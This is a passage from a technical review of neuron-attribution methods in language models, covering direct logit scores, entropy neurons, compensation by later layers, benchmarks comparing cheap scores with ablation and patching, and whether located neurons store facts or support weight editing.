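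A direct score does even better than co-ablation here if one measures it both before and after the removal. The change in each head's direct contribution picks out the backups 97% of the time. The score has an advantage because researchers originally identified these backups in much the same way, and using it requires knowing the answer and its rival beforehand. Still, the result suggests that the weakness comes from measuring only the normal run.

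The evidence outside this task is weaker. In all eight other models tested, adding the heads found by co-ablation gave a more complete account than adding random heads. But across other mechanisms, the score's average rank correlation with independently measured repair was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues tested the method on heads. Applying it to neurons would bring back the heavy computation of exhaustive ablation, since each candidate needs two reruns.

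Neurons can compensate for each other, as the group of six that shapes predictions after "an" showed. In models trained to reverse or sort sequences, Ye (2026) found in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* that ablating a set of early components together did 14 times the damage expected from ablating them separately. A low score on a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and it shouldn't automatically outweigh a high direct score.

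### Neurons that act through the normalisation

Some neurons affect the output without favouring any token. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes one in the last layer of a GPT-2 medium model. It had the 15th largest weights of the model's 98,304 neurons, but its effect on the logits varied less between tokens than any other neuron's. Training penalises large weights, so such a neuron probably does something. When the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, the normalisation scale $s$ rose sharply. The correct token's rank barely changed, but the model's probabilities became more spread out. Entropy is the usual measure of this spread, so the researchers called it an entropy neuron.

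Suppose "Paris" and "Lyon" are the only tokens. Without the neuron, the scale is 1 and their logits are 4 and 2, so "Paris" has a probability of 88%. The neuron adds a vector that is perpendicular to both unembedding rows, so its direct logit contribution is zero for both tokens. The vector is also perpendicular to the rest of the stream and 75% as long, so the scale rises to $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$. The logits become 3.2 and 1.6, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 83%.

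Real models can contain such vectors. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small have almost no influence on any logit, and that entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions. They replaced neurons' activations with their averages and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the scale frozen and once with it free to adjust. For some entropy neurons, the change with the scale frozen was a small fraction of the full change.

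The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small seems to make the model slightly worse when its prediction is right, but prevent very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. On repeated text, where models become very confident, capping the neuron's activation at its earlier average reduced the entropy by up to 70%. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in models as large as LLaMA2 7B, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that models have largely the same ones before and after post-training. Baroni and colleagues retrained GPT-2 medium without normalisation and found that ablating its three main entropy neurons then had no effect, which confirmed the mechanism.

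This matters more for explaining a model's confidence than its choice of answer. An entropy neuron can help explain why the model gave "Paris" 83% instead of 88%, but usually not why it preferred "Paris" to "Lyon". Occasionally it does affect the answer. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and then asked them to complete the same sentence. Ablating Phi-1.5's entropy neurons switched its answer from "English" to "Japanese". However, only 0.4% of the answers that had relied on the model's own knowledge switched to the false statement, compared with 0.2% after ablating random neurons.

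Freezing the scale makes other methods miss entropy neurons too. RelP treats the scale as a constant, so it should give an entropy neuron in the last layer a score near zero, even though it uses a backward pass. An ordinary gradient avoids this problem. So does the version of the log-probability score that normalises the stream separately before and after adding the neuron, which gives $\log 0.83 - \log 0.88 \approx -0.06$ in the example. One can also search for entropy neurons directly by looking for output vectors that barely affect the logits. Also requiring these vectors to be large works in GPT-2 but not in every model, since Tighidet and colleagues found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have relatively small output vectors.

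Gurnee and colleagues found another kind of neuron that direct scores miss. One neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium makes a head in layer 5 attend more to the first token of the text. The head copies little from that token, so the extra attention partly switches the head off. The query scores and RelP would also miss this neuron, since both hold attention weights fixed.

### Where direct scores are safest

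Direct scores are most reliable in the last feed-forward layer, because only the normalisation and the unembedding follow it. Stolfo and colleagues compared their entropy neurons with 100 random neurons from that layer of GPT-2 small. For the random neurons, they found no significant difference between the full effect and the effect with the normalisation scale frozen, so treating the scale as fixed works well for most neurons in that layer.

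Before that, a neuron's direct effect doesn't simply become more reliable with depth. In McGrath and colleagues' 32-layer model, compensation was most predictable at attention layer 23, where the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much later layers compensated. Yu and Ananiadou's highest-scoring neurons in Llama-7B came from layers 17 to 31, which includes this depth. A single neuron is far smaller than an attention layer, but this may not reduce the problem much, because McGrath and colleagues found that the compensation was roughly linear. A linear response would cancel the same fraction of a small effect as of a large one.

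Whether a direct score misleads also depends on the type of neuron. Gurnee and colleagues describe *prediction neurons*, which raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, and leave most others alone. Direct scores suit these neurons best, and they become more common from about halfway through the model. Near the very end, they are outnumbered by *suppression neurons*, which lower the logits of such a set. Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set. A suppression neuron for years might therefore get a negative score on a question whose answer is "1970", even though its activity is a sign that the model is predicting a year. The score is correct as a direct effect, but it doesn't mean that the neuron represents evidence against a year.

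One good defense of direct scores is that erasure doesn't make them wrong as a whole. The eraser has a direct score too, and with the scale frozen, all the contributions still add up to the logit. In the toy example, A scores +2 and B scores −2, which correctly sum to zero. The mistake is to report A without B, but avoiding it requires knowing that B responds to A, and the direct scores don't contain that information.

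They can also point to Yu and Ananiadou's ablation test, in which removing the top ten neurons more than halved the answer's average probability in Llama-7B, even though later layers could compensate. Any compensation was therefore far from complete, at least for the highest-scoring neurons.

Rushing and Nanda defend ablation with a similar argument. Finding the important components only requires separating them from the unimportant ones, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large error often won't put them in the wrong group. The same should apply to direct scores, except for borderline neurons and neurons, such as relays, whose direct effect is close to zero.

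Since a gradient for last-position neurons takes little more compute than a static score, one can also calculate both and look for neurons where they disagree. In the toy example, activation times gradient correctly gives A a score of 0 when B is an eraser and +2 when B is a relay. If B is a backup that stays off until A's output is almost gone, the static score and activation times gradient both give A +2. Ablating A alone would show that the model still works without it, and ablating A and B together would show that B compensates when A is removed.

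## Tests of cheap scores against causal measurements

Static scores, gradients and ablations can disagree about the same neuron, but toy examples don't show how often this happens in real models. Several studies have tested scores that take little compute against causal measurements. Their results vary a lot, partly because the studies define success differently.

### What counts as a correct attribution

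A causal test replaces some activations and reruns the model, and the choice of replacement can reverse a ranking. Suppose one neuron promotes all country names and another promotes only "Spain". On the prompt that names Barcelona and asks for the country, their activations are 4 and 1. Each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "Spain" for the country neuron and 1.5 for the Spain neuron. Ignoring later layers, the "Spain" logit falls by these amounts when one ablates each neuron:

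| Replacement value | Country neuron | Spain neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4 → 0, a fall of 2.0 | 1 → 0, a fall of 1.5 |
| Average over prompts about countries | 4 → 3.8, a fall of 0.1 | 1 → 0.1, a fall of 1.35 |
| Value on the Beijing prompt | 4 → 4, no fall | 1 → 0, a fall of 1.5 |

Static scores multiply the output vector by the neuron's whole activation, which in effect compares the neuron with zero, so zero-ablation tests suit them. Counterfactual ablation, which takes values from a second prompt, better suits scores that use the difference between the two activations, such as attribution patching. A static score for the difference between the logits of "Spain" and "China" would avoid much of this problem, because the country neuron adds about the same to both.

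It also matters whether one removes the selected neurons or keeps them and removes everything else. Suppose neurons A and B can each add 4 to the answer's lead over its rival, but together they also add only 4. Neuron C adds another 2, so the full lead is 6. Now compare two methods that each select two neurons:

| Selected neurons | Lead after removing them | Lead after keeping only them |
|---|---|---|
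| A and B | 2 | 4 |
| A and C | 4 | 6 |

Removing A and B does more damage than removing A and C, so the method that chose A and B scores better on the removal test. The method that chose A and C scores better when only the chosen neurons are kept, because those two reproduce the model's full lead. An editor who wants the model to forget the answer needs to know about both A and B, while someone looking for a small set of neurons that can do the task would prefer A and C.

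Faithfulness formalises the second test. Let $m$ be the quantity of interest, such as the lead. With $C$ the selected set, $N$ the intact model and $\varnothing$ the model with every candidate component ablated,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The pair A and C has a faithfulness of 100%, and the pair A and B has 67%. Arora and colleagues also report completeness, which applies the same formula to the components left after removing the selected set. The ideal completeness is 0, and A and B get 33% while A and C get 67%. Completeness is therefore a normalised version of the damage test.

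Faithfulness can exceed 100% if the selected set omits components that push against the answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two measures in their MIB benchmark, both calculated over ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. One is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards overshooting. The other is the area between the curve and 100%, which penalises it, so 0 is the best score. A static ranking that starts from the highest positive score would probably overshoot, because negative scores cancel much of the positive total in Llama-7B. Ranking by absolute value should do better on the second measure.

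Even exact measurements of single components can do badly on these tests. MIB treats a model as a graph of attention heads and feed-forward layers, and one method it tests patches every connection separately. In GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John, this method had the smallest distance from 100%, at 0.02. On the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its distance was 0.49, compared with 0.15 for a gradient approximation of the same patches.

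Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to implement a known circuit and measured how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one. Exact patching did so 28% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores. They suggest that exact patching did poorly because its long runtime meant using fewer examples, and that the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of many ablations together.

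### Activation size against gradients and pruning

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) compares a forward-only score with causal and gradient methods on single neurons. This score is a neuron's activation size times the length of its output vector, averaged over the tokens of a memorised text. The other methods are integrated gradients, ablating neurons one at a time, and two pruning methods that train a mask over all the neurons to switch off as many as possible while the model still reproduces the text.

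Their first benchmark creates a known location for a piece of information. They took 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked random neurons and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model had memorised it. A good method should then pick out the same neurons. The table gives the percentage of altered neurons recovered when the researchers altered 0.1% of neurons and each method selected 0.1% per layer:

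| Method | GPT-2 124M | GPT2-XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size times length | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Ablating one at a time | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | not run |
| Pruning (Hard Concrete) | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Chang and colleagues rank the forward-only score last overall, but in this test it beats integrated gradients on both Pythia models. When each method could select 0.5% of neurons, the gap on Pythia 6.9B widened, with 59.5% for the forward-only score and 39.6% for integrated gradients. This is possibly because the training lengthened the output vectors it altered, and the forward-only score includes their length. If so, the advantage wouldn't carry over to information a model learned in the ordinary way. The altered neurons are also an imperfect ground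 truth, since Chang and colleagues can't guarantee that they all help the model recall the sentence.

Their second benchmark uses texts that the models had already memorised, including quotations, licences and poems. They collected 505 texts for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT2-XL, and kept five of each set for tuning. For each text, they zeroed the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores in every layer except the lowest, then measured how many of the text's tokens the model still predicted correctly. They also measured the damage to the other memorised texts. The cells below give the fall in accuracy on the target text, then on the others, in percentage points:

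| Method | GPT2-XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size times length | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Ablating one at a time | 46.1 / 4.8 | 25.9 / 2.5 | not run |
| Pruning (Hard Concrete) | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Random | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

Integrated gradients did better than the forward-only score on all three models, most clearly in doing less damage to other texts. On Pythia 2.8B, the forward-only score removed nearly as much of the target text but did about three times as much damage to other texts. It seems to find neurons that are strongly active for many texts. Pruning removed the most target text, probably because it considers many neurons at once, but it also did the most damage to other texts on the Pythia models.

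Chang and colleagues' forward-only score ignores the answer, so its results are a poor guide to how the log-probability increase would perform. The same product was useless in Yu and Ananiadou's comparison of static scores.

In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) also used a forward-only baseline that ignores the answer. They asked Llama-2-7B 552 multiple-choice questions on school subjects and 600 in six languages, and located about 12 to 17 neurons per question. Their method, QRNCA, scores neurons with integrated gradients, gives less weight to those that score highly on many questions, and drops those that appear in more than 30% of the lists.

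To test a set of neurons, they doubled or zeroed its activations and divided the average change in the correct answer's probability by the change on unrelated questions:

| Method | Subjects, doubled | Subjects, zeroed | Languages, doubled | Languages, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 1.0 | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Highest activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Adapted knowledge neurons | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
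| QRNCA without down-weighting | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| QRNCA | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

Overall, the neurons with the highest activations did no better than random neurons. But on school subjects, the adapted version of Dai and colleagues' gradient method did no better than random neurons either. Much of QRNCA's advantage comes from filtering out shared neurons, which doesn't need gradients and could be applied to a static score too. The ratios are noisy when both changes are small, which may be why random neurons reached 2.0 in one column.

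Multiple-choice questions would be an especially hard test for a static score. The model outputs only a letter, so on a biology question a static score for "B" would favour neurons that promote "B" over neurons that encode biological knowledge. Chen and colleagues found such a neuron in the last layer, with "B" as its top token, and QRNCA removes it as a common neuron.

### Information flow routes

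MIB includes one method, from Ferrando and Voita's *Information Flow Routes* (2024), that scores components from a single forward pass, without a second prompt or a gradient. It works backwards from the final vector, keeping a connection when one component's output closely resembles the vector that the next component receives. In *LM Transparency Tool* (2024), Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues built an interactive program on this method that can also break a feed-forward layer down into neurons. They describe the method as about 100 times faster than typical patching, but they don't test its accuracy against interventions.

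Mueller and colleagues make this comparison on four tasks: sentences about two people, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not every model on every task. The distances below are averages of their published scores over the 11 columns of models and tasks, and lower is better. The last column shows results for the model with a known circuit, where higher is better.

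| Method | Average distance from full faithfulness | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Information flow routes | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| The same with integrated gradients over inputs | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Information flow routes were only slightly more faithful than random circuits on average, and were less faithful in three of the 11 columns. Their best result was on arithmetic in Llama, where they scored 0.22 against 0.75 for random circuits (lower is better). On the known circuit, however, they matched integrated gradients.

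The faithfulness test may partly explain this difference. Mueller and colleagues replaced the activations outside the circuit with values from a second prompt, so including a component that behaves the same on both prompts makes the circuit larger but no more faithful. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both information flow routes and patching to compare how models process different languages, observed that the routes tend to contain more generic components and form larger circuits. Like the country neuron, a generic component can be necessary for the answer but appear unimportant when the second prompt asks the same kind of question.

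Gradient scores also depend on how closely their setup matches the test's. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, attribution patching on connections scored 0.03 with activations from second prompts, which the test also used, and 0.29 with average activations.

Unlike the logit lens, information flow routes measure how much a component contributes to the next vector, regardless of whether it favours the answer. Their poor results are therefore only weak evidence against the log-probability increase, which measures whether a component favours the answer.

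In the table, scoring whole components also gave far worse results than scoring connections, even with gradients. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to their size measure, which counts a component as all of its outgoing connections. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found a similar gap when they studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt shifts a model's estimate. On Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scoring whole components by attribution patching gave areas under the faithfulness curve of 0.36 to 0.67, out of a maximum of 1, while scoring connections with integrated gradients gave 0.92 to 0.97. A list of important neurons also leaves out connections, so it might do badly on a benchmark like this even if its scores are accurate.

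### What NEAT compared

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) use the log-probability increase as a baseline for their own method, NEAT, which looks for neurons associated with a concept, such as hate speech, across many texts. They average the final-layer vectors of 2,000 hateful sentences and feed the average into GPT-2 large as if it were a token embedding. They then remove each neuron's contribution from its layer's output, apply the logit lens, and add up the absolute changes in log-probability for a list of hateful words. NEAT is also a direct score, because no later layer runs after the removal.

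In their review of earlier work, they correctly describe Yu and Ananiadou's score as the effect of adding a neuron. But in the experiment, they define the baseline as the fall in log-probability "upon ablation of neuron $(l,n)$", and apply it to the model's top prediction. The paper's formula fits two readings. If they reran the later layers, the baseline measured a total effect and wasn't static. If they applied the lens at the neuron's own layer, the baseline was static but still differed from Yu and Ananiadou's score, because the layer's other neurons were present. In the earlier example with two identical neurons, adding one of them raises the answer's log-probability by 1.81, but removing one from the pair lowers it by only 1.19.

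For the test, they zeroed the top ten neurons from each method and measured the probability of the last word in ten hateful sentences:

| Method | Average reciprocal rank | Average probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.000065 | 0.000005 | −12.2 |
| Log-probability baseline | 0.102 | 0.100 | −10.9 |
| Activation size | 0.180 | 0.007 | −5.2 |
| Log-probability of the neuron alone | 1.0 | 0.853 | −0.19 |

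Lower values mean more damage, and NEAT's average probability is about 19,000 times lower than the baseline's. This gap probably comes from one sentence. The baseline's averages are consistent with it destroying the prediction in nine sentences and leaving it almost untouched in the tenth. One probability close to 1 and nine close to 0 average to 0.1, and the baseline's average log-probability then implies an average of about −12.1 for the other nine, nearly the same as NEAT's.

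The damage is also suspiciously large. After the removal, the model did worse than guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which would give a log-probability of −10.8. Zeroing these ten neurons may have broken the model as a whole. A test on ordinary sentences would have shown whether it did, but Kavuri and colleagues report none for this experiment.

The baseline "activation size over rank" also has a problem. They define the rank as the answer's position in the model's output, which is the same for every neuron, so dividing by it can't change the order of the neurons. This would explain why the baseline has exactly the same averages as activation size alone. Yu and Ananiadou instead used the answer's rank in each neuron's readout.

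NEAT's experiment on gender has a better control. Removing 11 neurons associated with male stereotypes lowered the model's accuracy on men's biographies from 98% to 5%, while its accuracy on women's rose from 95% to 99%. Removing 11 neurons associated with female stereotypes had the opposite effect. The model only had to favour masculine or feminine words, so a constant push towards one set would produce this pattern regardless of the biography's content. Still, a direct score found neurons whose removal had a large and fairly specific total effect. Neither experiment included a gradient method or activation patching.

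### How accurate the gradient scores are

Gradient scores are a useful standard for static scores only if they predict interventions well. Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with exact patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For single neurons, they used the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, a pair of unrelated passages, and a set of prompts that the model should continue with "a" or "an". For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find and check the neurons with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than patching neurons in random order, in blocks or in random subsets, and was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages. They compared ranks, so their results don't measure how accurately attribution patching estimates the size of each effect.

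The method still missed a few important neurons, mostly because their direct effect and an opposing effect through later layers nearly cancelled. Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio of direct to total effect for the three neurons in Pythia-12B that improved most when they corrected for this. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. A static score would exaggerate the importance of the first two neurons but would still flag them for checking by patching. It would miss the third, which has no direct effect. Choosing candidates with both static and gradient scores could therefore catch neurons that a gradient alone would miss.

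They also give the median ratio of the size of a neuron's direct effect to the size of its total effect, which is the closest these studies come to comparing the two on the same neurons. The median over all neurons was 0 because six of the Barcelona prompt's seven tokens come before the last position, and neurons at those tokens have no direct path to the output. Among neurons with a direct path, the median was 0.77, which is encouraging for static scores at the last position. However, the ratio ignores signs, and a median over all such neurons is little evidence about the few with the largest effects.

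Arora and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a single backward pass can find a small set of neurons that does a task. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of sentence in which the verb must agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should rank "are" above "is". In harder versions, other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the selected set on another 40 pairs. In the test, they replaced the activations of all unselected neurons with their averages and measured how much of the correct verb form's lead over the incorrect form remained.

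With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four tasks. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used one. RelP also did better when both methods compared each neuron with zero, the version that is fairest to compare with a static score.

Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they selected coordinates of the feed-forward layers' outputs instead of neurons. They also report that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB. Subject-verb agreement is a simple choice between two verb forms, so these results may not extend to facts. The main comparison also doesn't include a static score.

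### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the log-probability increase with attribution patching on the same neurons. The forward-only scores they compare with gradients don't depend on the answer, so the log-probability increase might still work nearly as well as a gradient for neurons at the last position.

An experiment on Llama-7B could settle this:

1. Take 300 of Yu and Ananiadou's questions and pair each with another of the same type and length, such as the capitals of France and Italy.
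2. Score every feed-forward neuron at the last position with the log-probability increase, direct logit attribution on the difference between the two answers, attribution patching and RelP. State which normalisation scale the static scores use.
3. Ablate each neuron exactly, once with zero and once with its value from the paired question.
4. For each score, count how many of the 100 neurons with the largest true effects appear in its top 100 and its top 1,000.
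5. On new questions, remove the top neurons and then keep only the top neurons, for sets of 10 to 10,000. As controls, use neurons with similar activations from the same layers, and the top neurons for a different question.

The exhaustive ablations in step 3 should take less than four hours on one data-centre GPU, so computing time is no longer a good reason to leave them out. The four-hour figure is based on the earlier estimate of 23 seconds for a 20-token prompt when earlier results are reused.

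Steps 4 and 5 are both necessary because neurons can substitute for each other. A score might rank most of the neurons with large individual effects highly and still yield a poor set, as the exhaustive ablations did in Chang and colleagues' benchmarks. Repeating step 5 with neurons at all positions would show how much a static score loses by leaving out the neurons above "France".

Also testing a static score that weights competing tokens by the model's final probabilities, instead of the lens's, would help explain any difference between the original score and the gradient. If this score did as well as the gradient, the lens's early probabilities would be the cause, and fixing them would need no backward pass. If it did no better than the original score, the more likely cause would be that both static scores leave out the effects of later layers.

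## Whether high-scoring neurons store the fact

Even a static score that agreed perfectly with ablation wouldn't show where a model stores a fact. Ablation shows what the answer depends on in one run, while storage concerns what training wrote into the weights. People who call a neuron responsible for "Paris" may be making any of three claims:

- The neuron **influences** the answer: changing its activation changes the probability of "Paris".
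- The neuron **carries** the fact: its activation passes on information that distinguishes Paris from other answers.
- The neuron **stores** the fact: its weights contain the link between France and Paris. If the training texts had named Lyon as the capital, these weights would have come out differently.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" using three neurons. A lookup neuron at the word "France" responds to France and writes an arbitrary direction that stands for Paris. An attention head copies this direction to the last position, where a word neuron responds to it and adds 4 to the logit of "Paris". A grammar neuron, which is active on every question about capitals, subtracts 3 from the logit of "the". Without these neurons, the logits are 0 for "Paris", 0 for "Lyon" and 3 for "the", and the model can output only these three tokens.

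| Neuron | Log-probability score | "Paris" when one ablates it | Active when the question is about Italy? | Different weights if the capital were Lyon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | None (earlier position) | 96% → 33% | No | Yes |
| Word | Positive | 96% → 33% | No | No |
| Grammar | Positive | 96% → 72% | Yes | No |

The grammar neuron's activation stays the same when the question is about Italy, so patching in activations from that question shows that the neuron carries nothing specific to France. But ablation, patching and gradients don't distinguish the lookup neuron from the word neuron, because removing either one breaks the same chain. The static score identifies the word neuron but not the lookup neuron, which stores the fact.

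Editing a neuron doesn't show whether it stores the fact either. If someone rewrites the output vector of a neuron that promotes "Paris" so that it promotes "Lyon", the model will name Lyon as the capital of France. It may also say that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, because the original neuron helps with every answer that is "Paris".

A model can also fail to give an answer it has stored. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained one model on facts in five phrasings and another on the same facts as plain statements. They then trained both models identically on new facts, all written as statements. The models recalled the new facts almost equally well from statements, but differed sharply on other phrasings, such as "The capital of X:". Changing the hidden state just before the answer, without changing the weights, could enable or prevent retrieval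 of a fact. A neuron that writes to this state could therefore look essential in an ablation without storing anything about the fact.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The term "knowledge neurons" suggests storage. It comes from Dai and colleagues, who used it for neurons they had found with integrated gradients. According to Envisioning's *Knowledge Neurons*, their main practical claim is that, after locating a fact's neurons, one can update or erase the fact by changing feed-forward weights, without further training. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) challenged the thesis. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Localization* that the assumption behind it, that a few neurons hold each fact, may be too rigid.

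In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) used integrated gradients to rank neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small on 20 prompts with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whereas neurons that stored these facts should differ between prompts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average, while ablating attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. Balogh attributes the increase to the neurons promoting function words like "the" and "in", so that removing them leaves more probability for an answer that attention has already supplied.

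The rise is odd, because neurons with large positive scores should usually help the answer. One possible explanation is that the neurons were ranked by the absolute value of their scores. Either way, the overlap between prompts is a problem for Dai and colleagues' method. Their filter keeps neurons that recur across different wordings of one fact, so it easily lets through a neuron that is active on every prompt. QRNCA's filter, which drops neurons that recur across many questions, would probably remove such a neuron.

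In a second test, on 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the contributions of the layer's other neurons, starting with the largest. The correct answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. The word "second" ranked first after "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd after "France is". The layer evidently can't produce most of these answers by itself.

However, the study covers only one layer of a small model, and facts are unlikely to be stored there. Lv and colleagues had already found that the last layer of GPT-2 small pushes correct answers down. Balogh accepts earlier evidence that middle layers promote correct answers, and leaves open whether the neurons Dai and colleagues identified in BERT store facts. So the study is good evidence that integrated gradients can give high scores to neurons that store nothing relevant, but it provides little evidence about the middle layers.

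Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, tested whether rewording a question changes which neurons a method finds. They took 1,000 facts, wrote each in five ways, and located knowledge neurons in GPT-J for each version. The neuron overlap between versions of the same fact was 27.5% according to the paper's introduction and 37.3% according to its detailed results. The researchers concluded that individual facts cannot be localised.

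I think this conclusion is too strong for either figure.

The method picked about 15 of GPT-J's 458,752 neurons per prompt, so two random selections would share only about 0.003% of their neurons on average. The lists clearly reflect something stable, but it may be the answer word rather than the fact. For example, one test question asks for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. A neuron that promotes "French" would be selected for every wording of that question, and also for questions about other French speakers.

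Huang and colleagues also report that zeroing the located neurons lowered the answer's probability in 72.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for random neurons. This is weaker evidence against the located neurons than it appears, because it counts only the direction of each change. A fall from 20% to 19.99% counts as much as a fall to zero.

They had more success with what many examples have in common. When they averaged neuron scores over a dataset and kept the outliers, which they call capability neurons, they got an overlap of 96.42% on GSM8K, a set of elementary maths problems. But averaging over many problems would make almost any score more stable, so the high overlap doesn't show that the neurons store mathematical ability.

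Scores also seem to depend on the type of question. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons* that neurons that contribute strongly after "was created by" also contribute strongly after "was developed by". When they edit a fact, they therefore also train those neurons on other facts with the same relation, so that the edit doesn't damage those facts.

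Running the same analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned no facts, would be a useful control for any claim about storage. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that attribution and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of such networks. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon because the analysis hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Picking the ten best of 352,256 neurons and reading meaning into their top tokens carries a similar risk.

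### What a successful edit proves

Researchers often edit the weights they have located and, if the model then gives the new answer, take this as evidence that those weights stored the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) questioned this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that Hase's team found that causal tracing offers little insight into which feed-forward layer to edit. Huang and colleagues similarly found that editing other layers of GPT-J worked about as well as editing the layer identified by causal tracing.

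Pan and colleagues think the problem is that causal tracing is too coarse. Their own editor, FiNE, chooses individual neurons with a static score:

1. For each token $w$ of the old answer, score every feed-forward neuron at the last position by $m\,(r_w \cdot v)$, where $r_w$ is the token's raw unembedding row. This is the direct logit contribution without the final normalisation's scale and gain.
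2. Select the five highest-scoring neurons for each token, leaving out the last three layers.
3. Train a vector to add to each selected neuron's output vector, until the model gives the new answer. Penalties discourage the model from repeating that answer and from changing its predictions earlier in the prompt.

They compared FiNE with ROME, which Meng and colleagues built on causal tracing, and with its successor MEMIT. The table shows percentages for LLaMA-2-7B on a set of invented facts. They also ran FiNE with randomly chosen neurons:

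| Editor | Gives the new answer | Gives it under another name for the subject | Keeps other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 |
| MEMIT | 98.0 | 76.2 | 45.0 |
| FiNE | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| FiNE, random neurons | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |

FiNE's largest advantage over ROME is in the last column, but editing random neurons gives nearly the same advantage. It probably comes from changing fewer weights, since FiNE alters about 97,000 and ROME about 45 million. For example, when ROME changed the actress Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher, the model's output for her birthplace also changed to the Czech Republic, whereas it remained Seattle when FiNE made the same edit.

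Edits to neurons chosen by the static score carry over to other names for the subject better than edits to random neurons, by 16 points. In GPT-J, choosing neurons this way also raises the basic success rate from 85.6% to 99.8%. But the random neurons are again a weak control, because most of them are nearly inactive.

The selected neurons seem to resemble the example's word neuron more than its lookup neuron. For an Indian actress's citizenship, the top neuron in GPT-J has "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai" among its top tokens. It presumably helps with many questions about India, so editing it might change the model's answers about other people's citizenship. The benchmark can hardly detect such changes, because at most 0.9% of its tests for unwanted changes involve a different subject.

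Pan and colleagues also restricted FiNE to one layer at a time. At least 99% of edits succeeded whether the neurons came from layer 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of LLaMA-2. Since edits succeed at all these depths, we can't infer from a successful edit which layer stored the original fact. The choice of layer still matters for editing, because edits to layers 15 to 25 generalised better than edits to layer 5.

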